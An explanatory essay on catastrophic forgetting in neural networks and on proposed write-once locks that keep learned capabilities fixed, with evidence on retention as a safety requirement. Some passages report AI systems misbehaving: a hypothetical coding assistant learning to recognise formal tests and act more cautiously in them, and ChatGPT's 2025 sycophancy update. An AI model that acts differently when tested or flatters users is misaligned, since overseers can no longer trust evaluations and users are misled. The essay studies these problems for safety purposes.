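# Retaining earlier capabilities in continually learning AI systems, and the limits of write-once capability locks

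## How models forget and what a write-once lock is

Continual learning means learning from new data or experience over time without retraining from scratch. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, do this badly. Training one on something new can cause a sharp loss of earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A language model may lose skills, such as arithmetic or writing code. It may also lose safety behaviour, meaning conduct that developers train in to prevent harm, such as refusing dangerous requests. So a developer who tests a model and then trains it further cannot assume the old test results still hold.

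One proposed remedy is the write-once lock, a rule that allows later training to use a learned part of a system but not to change it. Whether this would help depends on how forgetting happens and on exactly what the lock keeps fixed.

### Shared weights

A neural network's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs to produce an output. A large language model has billions of weights, with no separate set for French or chemistry. During training, a program runs the network on an example, computes an error score called the loss, and slightly changes every weight in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. The program does this without checking the effect on other skills that depend on the same weights.

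Even a model with only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ can forget. Task A is to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), and task B is to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Suppose training on A has left both weights at 1, so the model gets A right but answers 1 on B. Training on B alone then raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because B's input multiplies $w_2$ by zero. The model now gets B right, but its answer on A has gone from 2 to 4. It would get both tasks right with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, but training on B did not lead to those weights because nothing in B's loss depended on A.

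Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, give the same explanation for full-sized networks: training on task B changes the weights that matter for task A. How much a model forgets depends heavily on how it is trained. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also tested the model on five other abilities: following instructions, solving number puzzles, mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model out of its refusals). Two of the runs used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They differed only in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and the batch size,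 the number of examples used for each update. A third run used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model produces.

| Training on MMLU | MMLU score | Average of five earlier abilities | Change in earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.04 | 56.27 | |
| Fine-tuning, high learning rate, large batches | 69.38 | 23.27 | −33.00 |
| Fine-tuning, low learning rate, small batches | 72.17 | 56.82 | +0.55 |
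| Reinforcement learning | 71.99 | 55.05 | −1.22 |

Forgetting is the score on earlier abilities before the update minus the score after it, which was 33 points in the worst run. Retention is the share of the earlier measured behaviour that survives, which in that run was about 41% of the original score. Joshi and colleagues call a drop of more than 2 points mild and one of more than 12 points catastrophic. The gentler fine-tuning run forgot less than the worst run and also did better on the new task.

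Both definitions depend on which tests are chosen. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of how researchers measure forgetting, concludes that most earlier work covers only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in real use. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues report in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* that a working group at an October 2025 seminar judged full retesting too expensive to repeat for large models at every update. A lower score is also ambiguous. In experiments on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, Joshi and colleagues found that the highest learning rate lowered scores by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form answers, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. They leave open whether the model had lost the knowledge or had become worse at producing it.

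### Three older families of remedy

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old tasks into the new training. In the two-weight model, training on A and B together leads to (3, −1), the one setting that satisfies both. But replay requires storing the old data, which developers often cannot share or even keep. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to replay old tasks without stored data. The researchers trained a small language model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with the result wrapped round at 1,000. Under ordinary training, accuracy on each old task collapsed as the next one began. In a second run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task, had the copy generate examples of the old tasks, and trained on those too. Forgetting disappeared. A similar method also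 worked on a one-billion-weight Llama model learning Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. In that experiment, the researchers generated samples by giving the model only the marker that opens a text, and penalised any drift in its predictions on those samples.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that replay requires a model to rehearse more and more material as its experience grows. Chaudhry (2026), in *Non-Interfering Weight Fields*, adds that replay offers no guarantee. This seems right even for self-generated samples, which protect only what they happen to cover.

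A second family does without old data and penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Its best-known member is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. While the network learns task B, training minimises

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1\,(w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2\,(w_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots + F_n\,(w_n - a_n)^2\right]$$

$w$ stands for all $n$ weights together, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and so on are the individual weights. $L_B(w)$ is the ordinary loss on task B. The bracket holds one term for each weight. In the first term, $a_1$ is the value $w_1$ had when training on task A ended, so the squared difference grows as $w_1$ moves away from that value. $F_1$ measures how important $w_1$ is to task A by estimating how steeply A's loss would rise if $w_1$ moved. It is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. $\lambda$ sets how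 much the old task matters relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

Because the springs act on each weight separately, they can leave the model wrong on both tasks. In the two-weight model, A depends equally on both weights, so $F_1 = F_2 = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$, and half the squared error as B's loss, training settles at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. Both answers are then wrong by 1, because nothing pulls $w_2$ down to offset the rise in $w_1$. Now suppose the model has a third weight, starting at zero, that B's input uses and A's does not. Its $F_3$ is zero, so it has no spring. Training raises it to 2, leaves the others unchanged, and gets both tasks right. Elastic weight consolidation depends on large networks having plenty of weights that earlier tasks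 barely use.

Early results supported this idea. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With plain training, the networks forgot the old tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved much of task A but left too little room to learn task B, while the weighted penalty allowed both. On ten Atari games, where a total score of 10 meant at least human level at every game, plain training never brought the total above 1, while the weighted penalty let one network learn several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues repeated the digit experiments in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025) and found much less forgetting than under plain training, with slightly worse learning of new tasks. However, these experiments used small networks and tidy tasks. Chaudhry's objection concerns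 long sequences of tasks, in which the penalties from different tasks eventually conflict.

The third family gives each task its own weights. Progressive neural networks, a 2016 design, freeze the existing weights and add a new column of weights for each task. A lighter version uses adapters, small sets of added weights that change the behaviour of a larger model whose own weights stay fixed. The old outputs cannot change if the old weights stay fixed and old inputs still pass only through them. However, the system grows with every task and needs a router to choose which adapters or modules handle each input.

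Freezing a model's original weights may not preserve its original behaviour if the added parts also act on old inputs. Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts, then retested it on unrelated questions. Updating all the weights cut the score by 89%. LoRA, a popular kind of adapter, leaves the original weights untouched, but the score still fell by 71% because an ordinary LoRA adapter acts on every input, old or new. The score fell by 11% with their own method, which updated only the slots in a large internal memory that the new fact used heavily and general text rarely used.

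Newer methods do not fit neatly into these families. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as both teacher and student. They show the teacher a worked example that the student does not see, and have the teacher train the student on the student's own answers. They report much less forgetting than with supervised fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues dispute how much of the advantage comes from the method. After they tuned both methods for retention as well as new skill, ordinary fine-tuning was competitive on two of three tasks.

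### Retention and plasticity

A model that is never trained again retains everything it learned. The hard part is combining retention with plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things well. The comparison by Joshi and colleagues shows this tradeoff on its third task, questions from the US bar exam. Fine-tuning with no limit on forgetting raised the bar-exam score by 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points of earlier ability. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most 2 points, the gain shrank to 7.3 points.

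Part of the reason may be how training changes the network internally. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a three-billion-weight model learning to answer science questions. Fine-tuning taught the model the task faster than reinforcement learning did, but it disrupted more of the internal circuits that supported earlier skills.

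Lin and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, but Marek and colleagues disagree. They trained two small models on English with a little Spanish mixed in, then trained both further on Spanish while penalising drift in their earlier predictions. The model that had first seen about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The model that had seen 17,000 per weight was nearly full, and every gain in Spanish came with some loss in English. On this account, the conflict becomes unavoidable only when a model runs out of capacity or when nothing in the new training represents the old skills. Running out of capacity is a practical concern because developers who want models that are cheap to run make them small and train them for very long, on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. Plasticity can also decline over long training even when nobody is trying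 to protect earlier skills.

Some researchers doubt that minimising forgetting is the right goal. Christopher Kanan argued at the 2025 seminar that the aim should be to maximise retained competence and useful transfer to new tasks per unit of computation.

### Learning after release

A released language model's weights usually stay fixed until the next version replaces it, although most discussions of forgetting assume that the weights change. The developer trains and tests each version before releasing it, so the test results describe the same weights that people use. If a system changes in use, the version that evaluators tested may no longer be the one that is running.

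*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where such change can happen. A system can learn in context, from what came up earlier in the same session, and this learning vanishes when the session ends. It can learn in external memory, by writing notes that it consults in later sessions. Or it can learn through changes to its weights. The paper describes the use of context and memory as widespread, and weight changes after release as still a matter of research. It calls for evaluators to test a system's behaviour as it develops over time, as well as at release.

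Developers' own descriptions match this picture as of late 2026. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps, and users can correct or delete what it has stored. A version OpenAI calls Dreaming V3 began to reach users in June 2026, and Thurrott reported that it updates the memories automatically in the background. Anthropic offers developers one tool that clears stale material from the context of a long session, and another that lets its model Claude keep notes in files that persist between sessions. Claude can create, read, update and delete these files, while the developer's application controls where they are stored. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar feature, in public beta, for agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

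All of these features store information outside the weights. OpenAI may also use chats from personal accounts to improve its models, if the account's settings allow it, so user conversations can reach the weights by this slower route. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, draw a similar distinction for robots between memory, which can grow without changing the weights, and retraining, which produces candidate weights that need validation before release.

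What an operator can undo depends on where the system stores what it learns. An operator can find and delete a bad entry in a memory file, but nobody can yet reliably remove a single lesson from billions of weights. Catastrophic forgetting occurs in the weights, which are also where write-once locks would apply. But stored notes change behaviour too. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that safety behaviour can wear away through any of the three channels, and a lock on weights closes only one of them.

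### What a write-once lock is

The phrase comes from Chaudhry, whose method lets a developer "commit" a capability, which means declaring it finished and locking it. A capability is something a model can do when properly prompted or trained to show it, whether or not it usually does. The definition of the lock doesn't specify what "alter" refers to, and proposals differ on this. The two-weight model, with task A locked and task B still to learn, shows how much the choice matters.

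| What stays fixed | Rule in the two-weight model | Result of then training on B |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$ | B stays wrong unless the model gets new weights |
| The function's outputs at chosen points | The answer to (1, 1) must stay 2 | Both tasks come out right, at (3, −1) |
| A permitted range of weights | Each weight must stay between 0.75 and 1.25 | B's answer rises from 1 to 1.25 at most |
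| A released file | A saved copy keeps both weights at 1 | A second copy learns B and may forget A; the saved copy still gets A right |

A lock on weights is the strictest kind and the easiest to check, since anyone can compare the weights before and after. But the LoRA result showed that it does not protect behaviour if new weights act on the same inputs.

A lock on outputs lets the weights move as long as certain outputs stay the same. Chaudhry's version records a function's outputs at sample points, called anchor points, and penalises later changes to them. This leaves more room to learn, but it also allows more unexpected changes between the anchor points. With weights (3, −1), the two-weight model still outputs 2 for the input (1, 1), but its output for (2, 1) has gone from 3 to 5.

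A permitted range sits between the two. In the example, simple addition proves that any weights between 0.75 and 1.25 keep A's answer between 1.5 and 2.5. If an error of 0.5 is acceptable, that range is a certified region, a set of weight values all proved to meet a stated requirement. The proof is far harder for a real network.

Locking a released file restricts training the least, because the developer stores that version and trains a copy. A digital fingerprint stored with the original would reveal any change to it. The old version stays intact, but users benefit only if they can still run it.

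None of these locks restricts who may use the capability. If a model has learned to write malicious software and its developer locks that skill, the model can still write malicious software for anyone whose prompt gets past its refusals, and the lock may stop later training from removing the skill. Restricting its use takes other tools, such as access controls, filters on requests and answers, or trained refusals. Trained refusals are also learned behaviour, so later training can erode them unless something protects them too.

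## The case for treating retention as a safety requirement

Researchers mostly treat forgetting as an engineering problem, because a developer who has paid to train a skill does not want to lose it. The argument that it is also a safety problem starts from how evaluators test AI systems.

### When a test result stops applying

An evaluation report is evidence about the risk to users only if the system they use still behaves like the one the evaluators tested. Once the weights have changed, someone has to either show that the relevant behaviour is unchanged or test again.

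The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, it updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Six months later, its users are relying on weights that nobody has tested. Security researchers doing legitimate work may have taught it more about attacking software. Users who object to a refusal often have honest reasons, so CodeBot may have learned to give in when people object. It may also have learned to recognize formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

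Only the weaker refusals are a loss of earlier behaviour. The knowledge of attacks and the ability to spot tests are gains, and requiring CodeBot to keep its old abilities would prevent neither. So the argument supports requiring that nothing the evaluators reported on should change without anyone noticing, which is broader than requiring retention alone.

Other safeguards also depend on the model staying the same. A model card, a developer's description of a model's tested abilities and limits, goes out of date as the model learns. After an accident, investigators may be unable to tell whether the original training or the later learning caused it. Auditors learn little from a single visit, and because no natural point separates one version from the next, it is hard even to say which model they audited.

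The AI researcher Stephanie Chan makes the same argument about model cards in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote first given in 2025 and updated in February 2026. Chan adds that safety training, like full retesting, is too expensive to repeat continually. In one of Chan's hypothetical cases, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. Repeating the same tests could also backfire, because a model that keeps learning may adapt to them.

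Chan does not think forgetting in general is getting worse. Large models have more capacity and less interference between tasks, and adapters and replay also help. But Chan worries that safety behaviour may be more fragile than skill, and cites evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour.

The argument applies to any update after which the developer repeats only some of the old tests. It does not depend on models changing their weights during use, which is still being researched.

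### Model developmental safety

*A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact version of a retention requirement. Li and colleagues object that continual-learning methods aim for good average performance over old and new tasks, because an average can hide a serious loss. Suppose an update makes a driving system 20 points better at recognising fog and 5 points worse at recognising snow. The average has gone up, but the car has lost part of an ability that engineers had already checked. Li and colleagues say that revalidation in autonomous driving could cost billions of dollars.

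They therefore require that no protected task get worse. If there are $m$ protected tasks, an update from $w_{\text{old}}$ to $w_{\text{new}}$ has "model developmental safety" when

$$\mathcal{L}_k(w_{\text{new}}) \le \mathcal{L}_k(w_{\text{old}}) \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, m$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the expected loss on task $k$ over all its possible inputs. The condition fails if the loss rises on even one task, however much it falls on the others.

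In practice a developer has only a sample of inputs for each task. Let $h_k(w)$ be the loss of the new weights on that sample minus the loss of the old ones, so that a positive value means the task has got worse. Training should then minimise the loss on the new task, $F(w)$, while keeping every $h_k(w)$ at zero or below. Li and colleagues approximate this by minimising

$$F(w) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\max(h_k(w),\,0)\big]^2$$

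The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A task that is no worse than before adds nothing to the sum. If a task gets worse, the penalty pulls training back with a force proportional to $\beta h_k(w)$, which fades as the task recovers. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, this method penalises only harm to the old tasks, not movement in the weights, so it allows the move to (3, −1) in the two-weight model. The drawback is that the developer must keep examples of every protected task, as in replay.

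Li and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, using photographs taken from cars. In each experiment they tried to improve accuracy on one category while protecting it on four or five others. The table gives the average accuracy on the target category over five runs and, in brackets, the number of runs in which no protected category lost accuracy.

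| Target category | Before | 100 examples per protected task | 1,000 examples | 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.6% | 93.6% (2 of 5) | 87.2% (3 of 5) | 87.2% (5 of 5) |
| Foggy | 39.5% | 57.2% (0 of 5) | 49.3% (3 of 5) | 42.8% (5 of 5) |
| Overcast | 73.6% | 87.9% (0 of 5) | 78.3% (1 of 5) | 75.3% (5 of 5) |

With enough examples, the method kept every protected category intact in every run, which six competing methods almost never did. But strict retention eliminated most of the learning in two of the three cases. The gain on overcast skies shrank from about 14 points to under 2, which is less than the spread between runs. Tunnels were the exception, probably because the starting model had seen no tunnel images in its driving data and so had much to gain.

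The method also worked with many constraints at once. On a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, Li and colleagues improved recognition of dressing rooms while protecting the other 364 categories. When they instead used a penalty with the same fixed weight for every category, about 30 of those categories got worse and the target did not improve. Repeated updates were harder. When the researchers improved accuracy on overcast skies and then on fog, the second update slightly lowered accuracy on snow, which the strict definition does not allow.

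The word "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a statistical bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every protected task,

$$\text{true rise in loss} \;\le\; \text{measured rise} + \frac{4C}{n^{\alpha}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of stored examples for that task, and $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on how flexible the model is. The bound assumes a loss between 0 and 1, such as an error rate. With five protected tasks, 4,000 examples of each and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 0.05. So a developer who measures no loss at all can rule out a true loss only above 5 percentage points, plus whatever the middle term adds. The measured results were much better than that, but they are measurements and not guarantees.

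The bound also covers only new inputs of the same kind as the stored ones. It does not cover images from a different camera, inputs designed to fool the model, or abilities that nobody put on the protected list.

Whether retention is a safety matter depends on the application. *Model Developmental Safety* (2024), a workshop version of the work, stressed safety-critical uses, while the longer paper refers to "cost-sensitive" ones and warns readers not to confuse its term with AI safety. Li and colleagues still say that any safety feature a developer has built and validated should survive later development. A developer could in principle add refusals to the list of protected tasks, but the experiments covered only image recognition.

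### Behaviour changes in released models

There is good evidence that released models change in ways their developers did not intend, but much less evidence that forgetting is the cause.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models then used in ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 also improved at questions that require several facts, answered fewer sensitive questions, and made more formatting mistakes in code.

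The fall on prime numbers looks most like forgetting, since a measured ability dropped sharply after an update. But 51% is about chance, and a model could score that either because it had lost the skill or because it had stopped working through the problem before answering. The researchers found signs that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which may explain several of the changes. They could not see what OpenAI had altered, so the cause remains unknown.

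The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a later ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. The update combined several changes that had looked good separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

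This was a side effect of an update, and OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the model had forgotten how to be candid. Training had rewarded agreeable answers, so the model gave more of them. A retention rule would have helped only if OpenAI had tested for sycophancy, and it had not. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

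*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single model name. The provider can point such a name at a new version without telling anyone. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. This shows that an unchanged name is weak evidence of unchanged behaviour, but, as with the 2023 study, it does not identify a cause. Kaplan also notes that neither study reports how small a change its method could reliably detect.

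Repeating a test after training can still miss a change in a model's behaviour. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave worse answers as the harmful share rose. A developer who retested the model only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have concluded that its behaviour had not changed.

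### How regulators treat planned changes

Medical regulators have had to decide what happens to an approval when the approved product keeps changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assess their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

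Healthcare Dive reported that the changes must be specific enough to test and must stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer must also say whether it will install them automatically or by hand. The medical device design company StarFish Medical notes that the guidance covers models that update automatically, which the industry calls continuous learning. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), explains that a change outside the plan can still require a new application.

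The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the original assessment must have covered them.

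*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European regulatory think tank CERRE, explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. Learning in use is therefore acceptable only within the limits that the provider set and assessed beforehand.

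Many ordinary updates are hard to classify under this test. CERRE gives the example of a company that retrains its hiring system on the past year's applications, which may slightly shift its accuracy for different groups. In another example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and pass its scores to other systems. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the systems that receive these scores now get inputs unlike those in their own tests and may perform worse, even though they are unchanged. Every component could pass its own retention test and the hospital could still be less safe.

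The rule fits general-purpose models poorly because they usually have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. The law firm Hogan Lovells says it is also unclear how the rule fits with the EU's separate law on medical devices. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The high-risk rules are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set them to start in December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did not change the exemption for learning systems.

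Both regulators allow a system's performance to change, so neither requires strict retention in Li and colleagues' sense. The manufacturer must say in advance how performance will change and show that the system will still meet the legal standard. That requirement seems more workable than zero loss on every task, which left little room for learning about overcast skies. But it is harder to apply to a system like CodeBot, whose developer cannot say in advance what its users will teach it.

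### Useful skill, safety behaviour and dangerous capability

The main objection to treating retention as a safety requirement is that a model can retain everything and still be unsafe. A retention rule, like a lock, would preserve bad behaviour and harmful skills such as writing malware. For example, a strict retention rule applied to GPT-4o on April 26, 2025 would have preserved its sycophancy.

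The objection is right, so developers should not require a model to keep everything it has learned. They can still specify what the model should keep, but to do so they have to treat useful skills, safety behaviour and dangerous capabilities separately.

Losing a useful skill is a safety problem when people rely on that skill to avoid harm, as they do when a car has to recognise snow. If a chatbot gets worse at writing sonnets, that is only a quality problem. Losing safety behaviour, however, makes a model more dangerous even if its skills stay the same, and it can happen while those skills improve. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models that kept training themselves became steadily more capable while their safety scores collapsed, unless the researchers constrained the training. The average of the two scores could have risen despite that collapse.

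Li and colleagues' inequality requires that the loss on a protected task not rise, but for a dangerous capability such as writing malware, a safety rule would require that the loss not fall, and a developer might want to raise it. Stability still has some value, because if the capability stays where evaluators measured it, the developer at least knows what the access controls and filters have to contain. An unmeasured increase, like the one in the CodeBot example, could leave those safeguards too weak.

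Sorting capabilities in this way is hard because the same skill can belong in more than one group. For example, finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Refusals probably depend on dangerous knowledge too, since a model that knows nothing about malware would struggle to recognise a disguised request for it. A developer who removes such knowledge to avoid the danger of retaining it may therefore weaken the model's refusals.

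## The case for locking each capability once it is learned

Once a developer has decided which capabilities a model must keep, training still has to preserve them. Li and colleagues' penalty takes effect only after performance on a protected task has declined, and its statistical guarantee allows some loss.

Designers of locks think a developer can do better by preventing training from changing the protected part of the model. If old inputs pass only through frozen weights, their outputs stay the same, even for inputs that nobody tested. The developer can know this without storing examples, and the old test results still apply.

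### Why soft penalties give way

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to important weights but does not prevent them. Chaudhry argues that this protection weakens as tasks accumulate and their penalties conflict. A large enough error on a new task can also outweigh the penalty.

Some evidence for this comes from training on long sequences of tasks. In *Latent-LoRA*, Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026) trained T5-Large, an older open language model, on 15 language tasks in turn, including summarising, answering questions and judging sentiment. With a single adapter and no protection, scores on the earlier tasks ended an average of 48 points below their peaks. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the drop to 27 points, which is still severe.

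Penalties do worst when tasks contradict each other. In *Cortex-Inspired Continual Learning*, McKee, Hazy and colleagues (2026) used the same pictures of handwritten digits for five tasks but shuffled the labels each time, so that a picture of a 3 might count as a 7 in one task and a 1 in the next. Elastic weight consolidation finished with an average accuracy of 25.5%, the same as no protection. One set of weights cannot give two different answers to the same picture. But the test put the method at a disadvantage, because the network had no information about which labelling applied, while the researchers' own system received a batch of labelled examples to work that out. When they shuffled the pixels instead of the labels, elastic weight consolidation averaged 94.1% over ten tasks, close to their system's 95.9%.

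Later training can conflict with safety training in the same way. If it rewards a model for complying with a request that the model used to refuse, the old and new training require different answers to the same input.

### From frozen columns to frozen neurons

Progressive networks were an early form of lock. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained one network, or column, on the first task and froze it. For each later task they added a new column, with side connections that let it use what the older columns had learned. In a system with three columns, a middle layer of the third column computes

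$$y = f\big(W x_3 + S_1 x_1 + S_2 x_2\big)$$

Here $y$ is the layer's output, and $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the previous layer's outputs in the first, second and third columns. $W$ holds the third column's weights for this layer, $S_1$ and $S_2$ hold the weights of its side connections from the two older columns, and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Because side connections run only from older columns to newer ones and the old weights are frozen, an old column computes exactly what it did before the new column was added. Later designs rely on the same reasoning.

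On a set of Atari games, networks with side connections to three older columns scored on average 41% more during training than networks that started from scratch, compared with 33% more for ordinary fine-tuning. But the system grows with every task, and somebody has to tell it which column to use. Because every new column connects to all the older ones, the number of side weights rises with the square of the number of tasks. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (November 2026) revives the design for robot arms and addresses part of this growth. It replaces each full side connection with a much smaller one and adds a learned gate that can shut it off when the older skill doesn't help.

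*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits multiple tasks into one network instead of adding columns. After training on a task, it sets the smallest 50% or 75% of that task's weights to zero, briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover accuracy, and then freezes them. The next task can train the zeroed weights and use the frozen ones without changing them. For each task, the system stores a mask that records which weights the task uses. When a user names an old task, its mask switches off all weights added since, so the network computes exactly what it did when it finished learning that task.

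The PackNet experiments started with a network that sorted ordinary photographs, then taught it to classify birds, cars and flowers. Freeing 75% of the weights for these later tasks raised the error on the original photographs from 28.4% to 30.9%, where it stayed as the network learned them. With a rival method that used a soft penalty to preserve the old outputs, the error ended at 39.2%. PackNet also fitted all four tasks into 595 megabytes, while four separate networks needed 2,173. However, the free weights eventually run out. If each task keeps a quarter of the weights still free when it begins, 32% of the network remains free after four tasks and 6% after ten.

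Dronen and Balestriero (2025), in *Eidetic Learning*, freeze whole neurons, the units that combine incoming signals and pass on a result. They state two conditions under which a network cannot forget. "Persistence" requires that the neurons an old task needs keep their weights. "Resistance" requires that neurons retrained for later tasks send nothing to those frozen neurons. Together, these conditions ensure that any given input produces the same signals in the old part of the network as before. Their system, EideticNet, meets both by freezing the important neurons and deleting every connection into them from retrained neurons. Connections in the other direction remain, so new tasks can build on old ones. On ten shuffled-pixel tasks, an EideticNet averaged 98.3%, against 98.5% for training on each task alone.

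An EideticNet also doesn't need a person to name the task. A final classifier uses the network's internal signals to predict which task an input belongs to. On 100 kinds of object divided into five tasks, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points. In one test with a smaller network and ten kinds of object, accuracy was about 71% when the system was always given the correct task and about 54% when it had to predict the task. The network had forgotten nothing, but the classifier sent many inputs to the wrong part of it. Training the classifier also requires examples from every task, so a developer has to keep the old data.

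Dronen and Balestriero tested only image networks. They think giving the same protection to self-attention layers is "challenging if not impossible". Today's language models depend on those layers to relate each word to the others around it.

The functional task networks of McKee and colleagues keep the parts separate from the start. Their system has 1,024 tiny networks that each output one number, and a final layer that combines the numbers into an answer. For each task, a mask selects 128 of the tiny networks and multiplies the outputs of the rest by zero. Training on that task then cannot change the unselected networks, for the same reason that training on task B did not change $w_2$ in the two-weight model. McKee and colleagues prove that if two tasks' masks select none of the same networks, training on the later task leaves the solution to the earlier one exactly unchanged.

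The system uses a batch of labelled examples to find an old task's mask again. It adjusts a trial mask to reduce the error, favours groups of neighbouring networks, and keeps the 128 that score highest. One adjustment was enough in an experiment on simple artificial data. On the shuffled labels, the system made 20 adjustments per search and reached 97.6% accuracy, losing only 0.4 percentage points on earlier tasks. The method suits systems that receive some correct answers before they act. A chatbot facing a new question usually has none, although McKee and colleagues suggest that predicting text could provide a similar signal.

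The system does not prevent masks from overlapping, and with 128 of the 1,024 networks in each mask, at most eight masks can be fully separate. Some masks in the ten-task experiment must therefore have overlapped, so the proof did not cover every pair of tasks. The average loss on earlier tasks was 1.9 points. McKee and colleagues also warn that training software can alter weights that the new task does not use. For example, many programs shrink every weight slightly at each step, and a developer has to turn this off for the locked parts.

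### Choosing the right adapter

For language models, designers usually freeze the whole base model and give each task its own adapter. This avoids the problem with self-attention because the base doesn't change. Answers to old inputs can still change if the system applies the wrong adapters to them.

Rahimi Azghan and colleagues show how much this matters. O-LoRA, an earlier method, freezes each adapter when its task is finished but applies all the adapters to every input. It lost an average of 17 points on the 15 tasks, although no old weight had changed. GainLoRA, which trains a gate to turn each adapter up or down, lost only 2 points. But its gates can forget too, so they needed further protection.

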